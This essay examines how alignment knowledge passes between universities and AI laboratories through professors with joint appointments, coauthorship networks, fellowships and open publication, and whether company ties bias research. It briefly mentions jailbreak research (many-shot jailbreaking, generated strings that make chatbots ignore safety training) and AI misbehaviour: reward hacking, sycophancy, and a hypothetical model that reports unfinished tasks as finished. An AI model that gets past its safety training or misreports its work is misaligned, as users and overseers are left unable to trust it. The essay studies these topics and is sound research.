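Companies act as if these researchers are valuable. Miserocchi and colleagues cite US Census data showing that the earnings of the top 1% of AI researchers have grown significantly since the 2010s. Like the shares that biotechnology firms gave their stars, these earnings reflect what companies expected to gain rather than what they received. Companies may also have been paying to keep a researcher away from a competitor.

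Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* describes research on how a move to industry changes scientists' patents as well as their papers. Patents are closer than papers to something a company can use, but counting each researcher's patents would still not show how the company would have done without that person. Zucker and colleagues could compare hundreds of biotechnology firms, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems. These companies differ enormously in computing power and money, so it would be difficult to separate the contribution of a few professors from other factors.

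## How alignment knowledge passes between universities and AI laboratories

Some of the best-known academics in alignment research also work for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. These professors may be the main way alignment knowledge moves between universities and companies. They see problems inside a company that outsiders don't, and they teach some of the students whom companies later hire.

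Professors with posts at both a university and a company may account for more of the important transfers of alignment techniques than any other channel, but no study found so far measures this directly. To test this hypothesis, a researcher could list techniques that moved from universities to companies, and others that moved the opposite way, and find out how each one crossed over. A company's staff might have read the paper, hired the student who wrote it, or learned the technique from a professor with two posts.

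Even this would not be quite enough, because the transfer might have happened without the professor. If a company's engineers had already read a paper when its author joined them part-time, the appointment may only have saved them a few weeks. It would therefore help to know whether techniques take much longer to reach a company after a joint appointment ends. If they do, the professor was probably important to the transfer.

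### Five professors and their posts

According to his website, Roger Grosse belongs to the technical staff of Anthropic's Alignment Science team and is also an associate professor of computer science at the University of Toronto. At Anthropic he works on training data attribution, which tries to identify the training examples responsible for a particular model behaviour. A profile of him by Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that gave him a fellowship in 2024, also lists both institutions. Neither source shows how he divides his time between them.

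Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, has the clearest joint appointment. He announced on his website that he would work part-time at both Harvard and OpenAI from the autumn of 2025. His Harvard title is Catalyst Professor. Douglas Melton, a stem-cell biologist who founded a company to develop his laboratory's treatment for type 1 diabetes, has the same title, according to the Harvard Gazette (2026).

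Samuel Bowman has been on academic leave from NYU since the summer of 2022 and spends most of his time leading a research group at Anthropic, according to his NYU page, parts of which are out of date. He continued to advise research at NYU but took no new students. His Foresight Institute page suggests a weaker tie, because he refers there to when he "was active at NYU" and says he led its Alignment Research Group in 2022–24. His page at MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors, still describes him as on leave. He has kept his title, but he may have brought much less knowledge back to NYU since 2024.

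David Duvenaud led a team of five at Anthropic from June 2023 to October 2024, according to his CV, designing evaluations that the company had committed to in its safety policy. He no longer works there. *David Duvenaud*, a profile by the non-profit AI safety organisation LawZero, lists him as an associate professor at the University of Toronto. Since 2016 he has also advised Element AI, Cohere and Workshop Labs, been a visiting researcher at Google Brain and co-founded a drug-design company.

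A profile by the research organisation FAR.AI lists Anca Dragan as director of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and associate professor at Berkeley. These titles don't show whether she has a joint appointment or is on leave.

Of the five, only Grosse and Barak clearly do both jobs at once. A study that relied on current titles would probably count Bowman and Dragan too, and one that pooled ten years of papers would add Duvenaud.

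### What can pass in each direction

| | From university to company | From company to university |
|---|---|---|
| Research questions | Problems with no immediate commercial use | Failures that appear in real products |
| Models and data | Little that the company lacks | Unreleased models, training data and user logs |
| Unpublished results | Early drafts and failed experiments | Internal tests and abandoned methods |
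| People | Graduates and professors | Returning staff, mentors and guest lecturers |

Duvenaud's career shows how a professor can bring back from a laboratory knowledge of which questions to study. He told Filan (2025), the host of a podcast about AI safety research, that he and Grosse decided around 2017 to work on AI safety and each took on doctoral students. While he was at Anthropic, its alignment science team grew from a small, experimental group into one with many capable researchers, so he decided to use the freedom of tenure to study problems that others had little incentive to work on. MATS's *David Duvenaud* describes his main subject as keeping states and institutions aligned with human interests once AI can do most of what people do.

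Someone who only read Anthropic's papers might have reached the same decision later, because papers describe finished work, while an employee also knows what colleagues have just started and how many people the company is hiring to do it. But Duvenaud acted on this knowledge after he had left the company, so the advantage does not depend on holding two posts at once.

Access to models is harder to bring back to the university. A professor employed by a company may be able to experiment on its unreleased models, but generally cannot share them with students at the university. Formal partnerships do not fully solve the problem. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, write that companies typically give their academic partners very limited access and require approval before publication.

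The transfer of unpublished results is the hardest to observe. For example, a professor who knows from confidential work that a method fails on large models could steer a student towards a different project without explaining why. This might save the student a year and would leave no trace in any paper. We can't tell how often this happens, and a strict confidentiality agreement might forbid even advice without an explanation.

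*Many-shot jailbreaking*, a 2024 paper that Duvenaud co-wrote, describes how to overcome a model's safety training by filling a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour. The paper's first author took a doctorate at Toronto, where Grosse was one of his supervisors, and now works on the same Anthropic team as Grosse. A student, his supervisor and Duvenaud, a professor on sabbatical, thus all connected Toronto to Anthropic. Any two of them could have carried knowledge between the institutions without the third, so it is difficult to call any one of them the main link.

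Working relationships can also outlast a job. Duvenaud's CV lists a 2024 paper on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, with Mrinank Sharma as first author and Bowman among the others. In 2026, after Duvenaud had returned to Toronto, he and Sharma published another paper together, on how people lose control of their own decisions in real-world use of language models. Real-world use is usually difficult to study without a company's logs, so contacts inside a company are valuable for such research.

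Barak's teaching reaches more people than a research collaboration. His Harvard course on alignment has run in 2025 and 2026, and students write up the lectures for his blog. Barak (2026) lists John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as a guest lecturer on a topic that includes reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well without doing what its developers wanted. A professor with company contacts may find it easier to recruit such speakers, but once the notes are online, anyone can learn from them without knowing Barak.

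These professors can contribute legitimacy as well as knowledge. Duvenaud told Filan that, before he went to Anthropic, he thought the safety community had hoped a mainstream academic like him would make it seem more legitimate. This is the signalling hypothesis applied to other researchers instead of investors.

### Whether the scarce know-how is now in the company

In 1976 Genentech needed Herbert Boyer because hardly anyone outside a few university laboratories could splice genes. In alignment research today, professors may instead join companies mainly to learn what the staff already know, in which case the university is the one that gains.

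Strauss and colleagues list information that only AI companies have, including records of how people use their models, safety incident reports, fine-tuning data and internal test results. They also found some evidence that companies and universities published less in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep drop at Google DeepMind. They cite a report that the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons. Duvenaud's account also suggests that companies have knowledge outsiders lack. He had attended alignment workshops for years, but told Filan that the one held just after his time at Anthropic was the first where he had a serious body of technical work to talk about.

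Jacob Tsimerman is a more extreme example. He won the Fields Medal in 2026 and soon afterwards announced that he would leave the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* reports that he thinks a machine-learning laboratory is the best place for him to do this work. He won the medal for work in number theory, so OpenAI presumably wanted his ability, his reputation or both, and can hardly have wanted him for scarce knowledge of how to align language models.

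However, outsiders lack much of what the companies have, such as user logs and models, only because the companies have not given permission to use it. This material can be sent to a stranger as a file, unlike Boyer's skill at gene splicing in the 1970s. A programme that gave university researchers access to it would achieve much of what a joint appointment does. Professors need to work beside a company's staff only to learn tacit skills, such as how to tell whether a surprising result comes from the model or from a mistake in the experiment.

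Universities also still supply some ideas. Strauss and colleagues suggest that academics often establish basic concepts, which companies then refine and apply. Their examples include the transformer, which came from Google, so they probably overstate the point. Grosse is a better example. He spent years at Toronto studying how neural networks change during training, and he describes his current aim on his website as applying that understanding to alignment. Anthropic benefits from knowledge he developed largely as an academic.

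The direction in which knowledge moves therefore seems to depend on the type of knowledge. Companies know more about how their newest models behave, while universities have more people who understand the mathematics or statistics that might explain that behavior. A joint appointment is most useful when each side has something the other needs, which was less true of Genentech in its early years.

If the companies do hold the scarcer knowledge, that is also a reason for researchers to hold two posts at once rather than move from one to the other. Gene splicing eventually became routine, and a scientist who had learned it once could keep using it, but a company's private knowledge changes with every model. What Duvenaud learned at Anthropic went out of date soon after he left in October 2024, whereas Grosse can keep learning about new models.

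### A coauthorship network of 200 papers

*What holds AI safety together?*, a study by social science doctoral students at Columbia University, comes closest to direct evidence for the hypothesis. The students collected 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, written by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and connected any two people who had written a paper together. Over 95% of the authors belonged to a single network, in which a chain of coauthors links any two people.

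The students then looked at authors who had listed different institutions on different papers. They made up less than 10% of all authors but more than 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness centrality. The students conclude that a small group of researchers with multiple affiliations holds the network together.

Betweenness centrality measures how often a person lies on the shortest paths connecting other people. Suppose Ann and Bill, who work at a university, write a paper with Carol, and Carol writes another with Dan and Eve, who work for a company. The other four people form six pairs. Ann and Bill are directly connected, and so are Dan and Eve, but the remaining four pairs are connected only through Carol, so she has a betweenness of 4 and everyone else has 0.

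Now suppose Bill and Dan write a paper together, so they no longer need Carol to reach each other. Ann can reach Dan through either Bill or Carol, so Bill and Carol get half a point each. Dan and Carol also split the point for connecting Bill to Eve. Carol still gets a full point only for connecting Ann to Eve.

| Person | Betweenness with two papers | Betweenness after Bill and Dan's paper |
|---|---|---|
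| Ann | 0 | 0 |
| Bill | 0 | 0.5 |
| Carol | 4 | 2 |
| Dan | 0 | 0.5 |
| Eve | 0 | 0 |

A single extra paper halves Carol's score. A collection that happened to leave out Bill and Dan's paper would make her look twice as important as she is. (The students also gave less weight to connections from papers with many authors, which this example ignores.)

The calculation doesn't use Carol's employer, so her score would be the same if she had held both posts at once, moved from the university to the company between the two papers, or never worked for the company. Her score also doesn't show whether Ann learned anything that Dan knew.

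The students report that most of the authors with more than one affiliation had changed jobs in mid-career. The 60% figure is therefore mainly evidence about job changes. The study does not distinguish professors who held two posts at once, so it can't show how much of the network depends on them.

The comparison itself also has a problem. Ten per cent of 1,815 is about 181 people. If they made up more than 60% of the authors above the 75th percentile, at most about 300 people were above it, but a quarter of 1,815 is about 450. Most authors probably had a betweenness of exactly zero, which would make the 75th percentile zero too and put anyone with any betweenness above it.

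An author with only one paper in the collection always scores zero, as Ann does, because that author's coauthors are all connected to each other. Such an author also cannot have listed different institutions on different papers. Both measures therefore require at least two papers, so some overlap between them is inevitable.

This alone could produce the students' result. Suppose 290 of the authors wrote two or more papers, all 290 had some betweenness, and 175 of them listed more than one institution. Authors with more than one affiliation would then be 9.6% of the total and 60.3% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness, as the students found. Yet among authors with at least two papers, changing institutions need not be related to high betweenness.

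The 290 is hypothetical, but most authors do normally appear only once. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, identified 20,690 authors of papers on AI safety or AI ethics, of whom only 22% had more than one paper in the data. The Columbia students say that multiply affiliated authors are overrepresented whatever threshold they use. Varying the threshold does not remove the problem, because the authors with the highest betweenness also tend to have written the most papers and so have had more opportunities to list a second institution. A fairer test would compare authors with the same number of papers.

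Roytburg and Miller studied how people connect research on AI safety with research on AI ethics, which focuses more on present harms such as unfair or biased decisions. They used 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and left out authors with only one paper. The best-connected 1% of the remaining authors, about 46 people, accounted for 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields.

Most of this concentration arises because some people write with many more coauthors than others do, so it is weak evidence that the fields depend on a few exceptional people who understand both. When Roytburg and Miller kept the network as it was and shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the authors, the figure was still 52.9%. Removing the 50 best-connected authors reduced the share to 13.2%, but with shuffled labels it fell almost as far, to 14.1%. These results concern fields, not employers,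 but they suggest that prolific authors will look like indispensable bridges between any two groups in almost any coauthorship network.

The choice of papers could also favour prominent people. The Columbia students built the collection by hand to capture the papers that practitioners regard as the core of the field. They started with landmark papers, followed discussions on social media and alignment researchers' forums, and searched for the work of prominent researchers. A search for one researcher's work can add several papers by that person, which tends to increase their betweenness and the chance of finding a second institution for them. The students also checked the collection against four reading lists, including Barak's Harvard syllabus, so a professor with two posts helped to define the core.

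The students asked readers to point out omissions, and several thought that 200 papers was too few. One reader said that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and estimated that including similar programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. The reader also suggested that these programmes might make universities look too central, because the programmes borrow mentors from other institutions. The students agreed that this was possible and added that fellows might also list the university where they are studying for a degree. They plan to compare their results with a larger, less selective collection.

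The comparison of institutions may be more informative than the comparison of individuals. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were the three institutions that produced the most papers, but they ranked much lower than elite universities on a measure of connection to other well-connected institutions. The companies' researchers seem to write mostly with their own colleagues. If so, either little alignment knowledge passes between companies and universities, or most of it passes in ways that do not produce joint papers.

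### Job changes, fellowships and open publication

Strauss and colleagues examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability, from January 2020 to March 2025, by authors at five leading companies and six American universities. They found surprisingly little coauthorship between the two groups, but remark that academic experts constantly move to company laboratories and back. If this is right, people who change jobs carry much of the knowledge between universities and companies.

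Strauss and colleagues say this only in a footnote, though, and give no figures. Their method also obscures people with joint appointments, because they assigned each author a single institution. A professor who listed both NYU and Anthropic on a paper would count for only one. Their six universities did not include Toronto or Harvard, so the data would miss the university side of any paper by Grosse, Duvenaud or Barak. There may be more joint work than they could detect.

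Many more people can take a job at a company than can hold a joint appointment. A company that wants to learn a method from a university can employ the doctoral student who developed it full-time, without negotiating with another employer. For moving knowledge from universities to companies, I expect hiring to matter more than a handful of professors with joint appointments. But if fewer people return to universities than leave them, a professor who still teaches while working for a company could be unusually important for bringing knowledge back, so the hypothesis is more plausible in that direction.

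Fellowships offer another way for company researchers to teach outsiders. A 2026 count found 2,328 papers on AI safety at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019, or 4.2% of all accepted papers. A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts. The project then searched the full texts for links to a list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders, and attributed each linked paper to the organisation that appeared to have led it.

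| Organisation | Papers it led | Papers listing it as an affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 48 | – |
| Mila, an AI institute in Montreal | 46 | – |
| Google DeepMind | 42 | 107 |
| OpenAI | – | 74 |
| Anthropic | – | 51 |

MATS came first, but its lead depends on the counting rules. A fellowship programme could get credit for a paper that mentioned it only in the acknowledgements, while a company got credit only if its employees had led the work. The rules also made it easier for Mila to get credit. If we count every paper with at least one author from the organisation, the companies are far ahead. Google DeepMind's researchers contributed to about 65 papers that somebody else led, which suggests that company staff collaborate with outsiders or supervise them fairly often.

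Some MATS mentors are themselves professors with two posts, so MATS should not be treated as a rival to such professors. According to MATS's *Roger Grosse*, he supervises fellows in Toronto on ways to improve training data attribution, which he also works on at Anthropic. He offers them ready-made projects but lets exceptional fellows pursue their own ideas. If one of these projects became a conference paper, a count of papers could credit it to MATS, even though the fellow had learned the method from a professor with posts at Toronto and Anthropic.

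About 600 of the safety papers had a confirmed link to an organisation or funder on the list and roughly 1,700 did not, although the search probably missed about a tenth of the affiliations. Researchers outside the main alignment organisations now write most of the safety papers at these conferences, and many of them presumably work in ordinary university departments. Few of them can have worked with Grosse or Barak, so they must have learned what they needed elsewhere.

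Open publication is the obvious way for alignment knowledge to pass between universities and AI laboratories. The companies in Strauss and colleagues' data contributed 383 of the safety and reliability papers, which anyone could read. The theory of tacit knowledge suggests that papers should transfer knowledge better in alignment than they did in gene splicing, because many alignment methods modify ordinary machine-learning techniques that thousands of graduate students already know. Researchers can also share their code along with the description, and a student who has never met the researchers can often run the same experiment on a publicly available model.

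Publication is a less effective way to pass on research that a company has not finished or does not want competitors to see. The conference count also leaves out preprints, reports and blog posts, where a lot of alignment research first appears, and it does not show whether anyone at a company used the papers it includes. The 1,700 papers with no confirmed link to a company are evidence that people can learn enough to publish without one, but weaker evidence that these people know as much as the companies' own staff.

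Outside evaluators working inside AI companies may soon provide another channel. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to admitting them. ANI (2026), an Indian news agency, reported that Sam Altman had pledged to do the same at OpenAI. The evaluators might see unreleased models and internal results that only employees see now, without taking a job at the company. Whether universities would learn anything from them depends on who the evaluators are and what their confidentiality agreements let them repeat.

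## Whether company ties change what professors study and report

Suppose an AI company employs a professor two days a week, and its newest model sometimes reports unfinished tasks as finished. The tie could affect what others learn about this problem in four ways. The professor might work on a topic that matters more to the company and never notice the problem. The company might hold back the paper until it had fixed the model. The professor might publish on time but describe the problem as rare and easy to correct. Or the professor might write about the same problem in competitors' models and leave out the employer's.

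Researchers can survey scientists about their topics and publication delays, and can compare the conclusions of published papers. Findings that scientists withhold are much harder to measure because there are no papers to count. The best evidence on topics, delays and conclusions comes from biomedicine, where companies have funded university research for decades and most clinical trial reports name the funder.

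### What life scientists said about topics and delays

In 1994 and 1995, Blumenthal, Campbell and Causino surveyed life scientists at the 50 American universities with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health. Of the 2,052 who replied (a 65% response rate), 28% had research funding from industry. Of those scientists, 35% said they had taken commercial considerations into account when choosing topics, compared with 14% of the others. They were also more likely to say that their work had produced trade secrets (14.5% compared with 4.7%).

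The money may not have changed anyone's topic, since a drug company has an obvious reason to fund a biologist who already wants to develop a drug. Blumenthal, Gluck and Louis found a similar pattern in an earlier survey of biotechnology faculty and said it did not establish cause. However, some scientists may not want to admit commercial motives, even in a questionnaire, so the true figures could be higher.

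Blumenthal (1997) examined secrecy, apparently using the same survey. About 20% of the scientists had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years, and about 9% had refused to share results with other university scientists. Delayed publication was more likely among scientists with industry research relationships (odds ratio 1.34) and those commercialising their own research (odds ratio 3.15).

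If 15% of scientists with neither kind of tie had delayed a paper, these ratios would imply about 19% for those with a research relationship and 36% for those commercialising their work. A scientist's own commercial stake thus predicted delay much better than a company's support for the research. Part of this difference is almost automatic, because the survey counted delays to allow for a patent application, and people who don't commercialise their research have little reason to apply for patents. The overall figure of 20% also includes delays to protect a scientific lead, which is ordinary academic rivalry, and to slow the spread of undesired results, which is much more worrying.

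HealthDay's *Secrecy Becoming Common in Scientific Research* reports that in a later survey of more than 1,800 life scientists, 44% of geneticists and 32% of the others had withheld data. Those who withheld data were more likely to have industry ties beyond research funding. Bioethics Today's *Research Secrecy Revealed* explains that the survey also asked whether scientists had avoided mentioning unpublished work in casual conversation. Because of this broader definition, the percentages do not show that secrecy had increased since the 1990s.

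Industry funding did not seem to make professors less productive overall. *Managing the Triple Helix in the Life Sciences*, the survey team's article in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that faculty with industry funding in the 1990s survey had published an average of 14.6 articles in three years, compared with 10.1 for those without. But faculty who got more than two-thirds of their research support from industry published less than those who got a smaller share, and their articles were less influential than those by scientists with no industry support.

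### Industry-sponsored trials

Drug trials are better for studying whether company ties affect conclusions, because a trial usually tests whether a particular product works. Bekelman, Li and Gross (2003), in *Scope and impact of financial conflicts of interest in biomedical research*, combined eight articles comparing a total of 1,140 studies by their source of funding. Industry-sponsored studies were more likely to have conclusions that favoured industry (odds ratio 3.60).

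A larger review, Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh and colleagues, covered 75 papers on trials of drugs and medical devices. The main results for industry-sponsored trials relative to other trials were:

| Outcome | Papers | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results show that the product works | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 |
| Favourable results on harms | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 |
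| Overall conclusions favour the product | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 13 | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 |
| Conclusions agree with results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 |

The risk ratio of 1.34 and the odds ratio of 3.60 can describe effects of similar size, because the first compares proportions and the second compares odds. If 60% of independent trials reached favourable conclusions, a risk ratio of 1.34 would imply 80% for sponsored trials, and an odds ratio of 3.60 would imply 84%. The reviewers rated the evidence on conclusions as low quality and the evidence on whether products worked as moderate quality. The estimate for harms is too imprecise to show whether sponsorship makes a difference.

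The usual reply is that companies test different things. A company has little reason to pay for an expensive trial of a drug it expects to fail. If companies tested drugs that each had an 80% chance of success, and universities tested drugs with a 60% chance, the risk ratio would be 1.33, close to what the reviewers found, even if everyone reported their results honestly. The 1990s survey team similarly noted that industry may fund research that is likely to turn out well or that addresses different questions.

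A company can get a favourable result by choosing an easy comparison, such as testing its painkiller against a placebo instead of the best existing painkiller. Bekelman said in *Study finds conflicts of interest pollute science* that industry tends to sponsor trial designs that favour it. The results of such a trial may be accurate but still mislead doctors, who want to know which painkiller to prescribe.

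Differences in which drugs companies test also do not explain why the conclusions of sponsored trials matched their own results less often, because a trial's conclusion should follow from its data whatever the drug. This mismatch is the best evidence in the review that sponsorship affects how researchers describe their findings, though it comes from only six papers. Poor methods, as measured by the standard checks, did not explain the favourable results either. Sponsored trials did as well as the others on most checks and better on blinding, which keeps participants or researchers from knowing who received which treatment.

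Academic involvement may reduce the tendency of industry-sponsored trials to favour the sponsor, without removing it. Siena and colleagues (2023), in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, examined 409 highly cited trials with industry sponsorship. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those that also had other funders. They favoured the sponsor in 91% of trials with a company employee among the authors and 79% of those without one. Favourable results may attract more citations, which would raise all four figures.

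A professor's name on a trial report does not show that the professor controlled the data. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, studied 69 industry-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet*. Academic authors had entered the data without involving the sponsor or a contractor in only one of these trials.

Most AI papers' results don't help or harm a sponsor as clearly as a drug trial's do, so the size of the effect in drug trials may not apply to them. They are more like basic science, where researchers know less about the effects of industry money, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*. The closest AI equivalent to a drug trial is a safety evaluation of a company's model, because it tests a particular product and the company has a clear interest in the result.

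### Big Tech funding and the tobacco comparison

Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for funding from 14 technology companies. They classed 49 professors as AI ethics faculty, meaning that each had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI since 2015. They could determine the funding of only 33 of these professors, of whom 19 (58%) had received money from at least one of the companies.

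| Professors | Total | Funding known | Funded by Big Tech | Share of known | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 149 | 77 | 52% | 29% |
| AI | 135 | 83 | 48 | 58% | 36% |
| Ethics of AI | 49 | 33 | 19 | 58% | 39% |

The true share for ethics could be anywhere from 39%, if none of the 16 professors whose funding was unknown had received money, to 71%, if all of them had. Among professors whose funding was known, the share was the same for ethics as for AI in general, so there is no sign here that companies targeted ethics. Professors counted as funded if they had received even one award at any point in their career.

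Abdalla and Abdalla also used a broader measure, which added graduate fellowships and any past employment, including internships. By this measure, 32 of the 33 ethics professors had a tie. Mohamed Abdalla, a former Google intern, would have counted as tied too. It is hard to learn much from a measure that includes nearly everyone, and neither measure shows whether the professors' views had changed.

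The tobacco comparison is more useful as a list of methods to look for than as evidence that technology companies use them. The tobacco industry's research council refused to fund proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive, and it paid for research into other causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. We know this was deliberate because lawsuits forced the companies to release internal documents. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that they have no such evidence about technology companies' intentions. They also say they chose tobacco partly because readers already had a strong negative reaction to it.

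Technology companies sponsor the main AI conferences. Abdalla and Abdalla found that at NeurIPS, one of the largest, nearly every ethics workshop from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser with a recent tie to a technology company. They also cite reporting on leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research.

The comparison with tobacco is weakest for alignment research. Tobacco companies avoided paying for evidence that their product was dangerous, whereas AI companies employ people to find dangerous behaviour in their models and often publish the results. Anthropic, for example, published a method for defeating its own product's safety training, called many-shot jailbreaking. A critic could reply that companies prefer this kind of danger because it calls for more research by the companies, and that they would be less willing to fund research on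 whether they should build the models at all. Counting critical papers would not detect this effect, because it would change which topics are studied.

Interviews are better at showing how researchers adapt to funders. For *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research*, Berman, Williams and Cohen (2024) interviewed 90 academics in six university AI networks in the United States, Britain and Australia. Some said they had adjusted their research agendas to suit industry. Others described their work in terms that companies would find more appealing, which may have changed the presentation more than the research itself. Several worried more about companies losing interest in their research than about companies interfering with it.

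Universities and public funders encouraged these ties by rewarding academics who found industry partners. A professor may therefore choose a topic that appeals to companies to win a government grant, even without receiving anything from a company. The interviews show how this influence works but not how common it is, because Berman and colleagues do not say how many of the 90 had changed their topics, and their participants all belonged to networks that brand themselves with AI.

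Industry-funded AI papers tend to cite each other. This could help spread a company's view of a problem, but it could also happen because the papers use similar large models and study similar problems, so it doesn't show whether funding biases the research.

### Ties that papers do not disclose

Social media research provides better evidence about undisclosed ties, and, as in AI research, the companies control most of the data. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) studied 295 papers by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who, within the three to five years covered by each journal's disclosure rules, had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them, or written papers with their employees.

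They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% mentioned any tie to industry. *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (Kupferschmidt, 2026) takes its figure from the difference between these percentages. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

The most common tie was co-writing a paper with a company employee. Many scientists would not consider this a conflict of interest, so a missing disclosure may reflect a misunderstanding of the rules more than an attempt to hide something. However, public records miss shares, consulting fees and many gifts. When the researchers checked the records against journal editors' CVs, they found that the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

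The ties were concentrated among prominent researchers. Only 21% of authors had a tie, but authors with six or more of these papers almost always did. This matters for peer review because journals tend to ask prominent researchers to judge other people's work. About a third of the papers handled by academic editors had an editor with a recent tie to industry. Among 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named, about 30% had one.

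From these figures, the researchers estimate that only one paper in five had no tie to industry through its authors, editor or reviewers. The estimate depends on anonymous reviewers having as many ties as the named ones, who were few and chose to reveal their identities. The researchers also count an article as tied to industry if just one reviewer has written one paper with a Google employee.

In the social media study, papers on why people share misinformation had more company ties than average, while those on how platforms work had fewer. This would suit a company that preferred to blame users for its problems. But the study could not show whether companies had changed researchers' interests or chosen scientists who already studied users. Yue's comparison of papers by the same AI researchers is stronger evidence that topics change, because each researcher did less medical work with company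 teams. The social media study compared broad topics and did not test whether tied and independent researchers reached different conclusions about the same question.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025), an essay, explains how companies can bias a field without anyone acting dishonestly. If half the scientists in a field expect a product to be harmless, a company can fund that half without interfering in their research. They will publish more, win promotion and train more students, and the field will gradually come to share their view even though no one has changed their mind.

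The essay also shows how much can depend on statistical choices. Meta's researchers had used a lenient threshold (p < 0.1) in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being. In a study of the 2020 American election, conducted jointly with academics, leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump, with a p-value of 0.015. After the researchers corrected for having tested many outcomes, the p-value rose to 0.076 and they treated the result as not significant, though it would have passed the more lenient threshold. The difference does not prove bias, because correcting for many tests is good practice and the two studies had different purposes. But someone comparing Meta's benefits with its harms would need to check that the researchers had judged both by the same standard.

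A company's control of its product can also affect the work of academics who analyse the data honestly. During the election research, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which the published papers did not initially disclose. Critics argued that one study's results were probably due to changes in the algorithm. According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, the researchers replied that the results still held, though they "might have been different" if Facebook had changed the algorithm differently.

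### Conflicts in alignment work

A professor who evaluates an employer's model has some of the same choices as the designer of a drug trial. They can decide which dangerous behaviour to test for, how hard to try to produce it and how often it must occur before they call the model unsafe. Suppose a model helps with a dangerous request in 2 of 100 attempts. One researcher might write that it refused 98% of the time, and another that a determined user would succeed after about 50 attempts. Both are accurate, but the company would probably prefer the first.

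Shares make this conflict worse than a fixed fee does, because their value depends on the company's reputation. A professor with shares worth $2 million would lose $100,000 if a damaging report cut the share price by 5%, but would lose much more if a hidden problem later caused a disaster. Shares therefore give a professor good reason to report serious problems inside the company but less reason to report them to the public. A company salary may instead make the professor worry about losing access or the job itself.

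An alignment researcher also earns academic credit for finding failures, which a doctor running a drug trial usually does not. This may offset some of the bias towards the employer. But the professor could earn the same credit without hurting the employer by finding failures in a competitor's model. A series of papers about competitors could then be accurate and still give a false impression of which company is safest.

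Company ties can also bias peer review. Suppose a professor who works for Anthropic reviews a paper by OpenAI's staff on a new way to monitor models. The professor could delay the paper, ask for unreasonable experiments or learn about the method before other competitors do. Removing the authors' names does not help much if the paper describes a model that only one company could have built. A professor may also be lenient towards a paper that supports their own company's approach.

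In the social media study by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 11% of the papers handled by editors with industry ties were by those editors' recent coauthors. No independent editor had handled a coauthor's paper. A journal or conference could choose only reviewers with no company ties, but it might have few experts left. In a field as small as alignment, many qualified reviewers will have worked with the authors or for one of their competitors.

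Governments have a similar difficulty when they look for advice, since someone who has worked on unreleased models may know much more than an independent academic. Such an adviser could be biased in either direction. A professor with shares in an AI company might play down the risks to avoid regulation, or might support strict rules that the company already meets and its smaller competitors can't afford. Officials could weigh the advice better if they knew about the shares, but they don't always find out. Abdalla and Abdalla describe how Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, cited a paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning that Google had funded it.

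Zico Kolter's role is different because he oversees the company rather than doing research for it. He heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. The next month, OpenAI announced that he would chair the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a model's release over safety concerns. Kolter was well qualified for this, having co-written a 2023 paper that showed how to automatically generate strings of text that made chatbots, including OpenAI's, ignore their safety training.

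A professor on a company committee that votes on whether to delay products has to judge the company while relying on it for information. The company needs the revenue from those products, and owning shares in it would make the vote harder. A university post helps, because a professor who resigned from the committee in protest would still have a career. But the professor's department may want research funding from the company, and its graduates may want jobs there.

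The professor's own research could also suffer. A committee chair who discovered a new attack on OpenAI's models would have to avoid using confidential information, and readers might wonder why a later paper covered only competitors' models. None of this is evidence that Kolter has made a biased decision, but outsiders would struggle to tell if he had, because a model's release does not show whether the committee asked for changes first.

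### What insiders can find

The main defence of these ties is that some problems are visible only from inside a company. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who are critical of industry influence, still give a good example. Meta found in internal research that 10.5% of the content shown to teenagers with concerns about their bodies was related to eating disorders, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. Outside researchers could not have found this without data on what the teenagers saw. Meta later agreed to share data on teenagers with four academic laboratories, but did not allow them to request the specific content that users saw.

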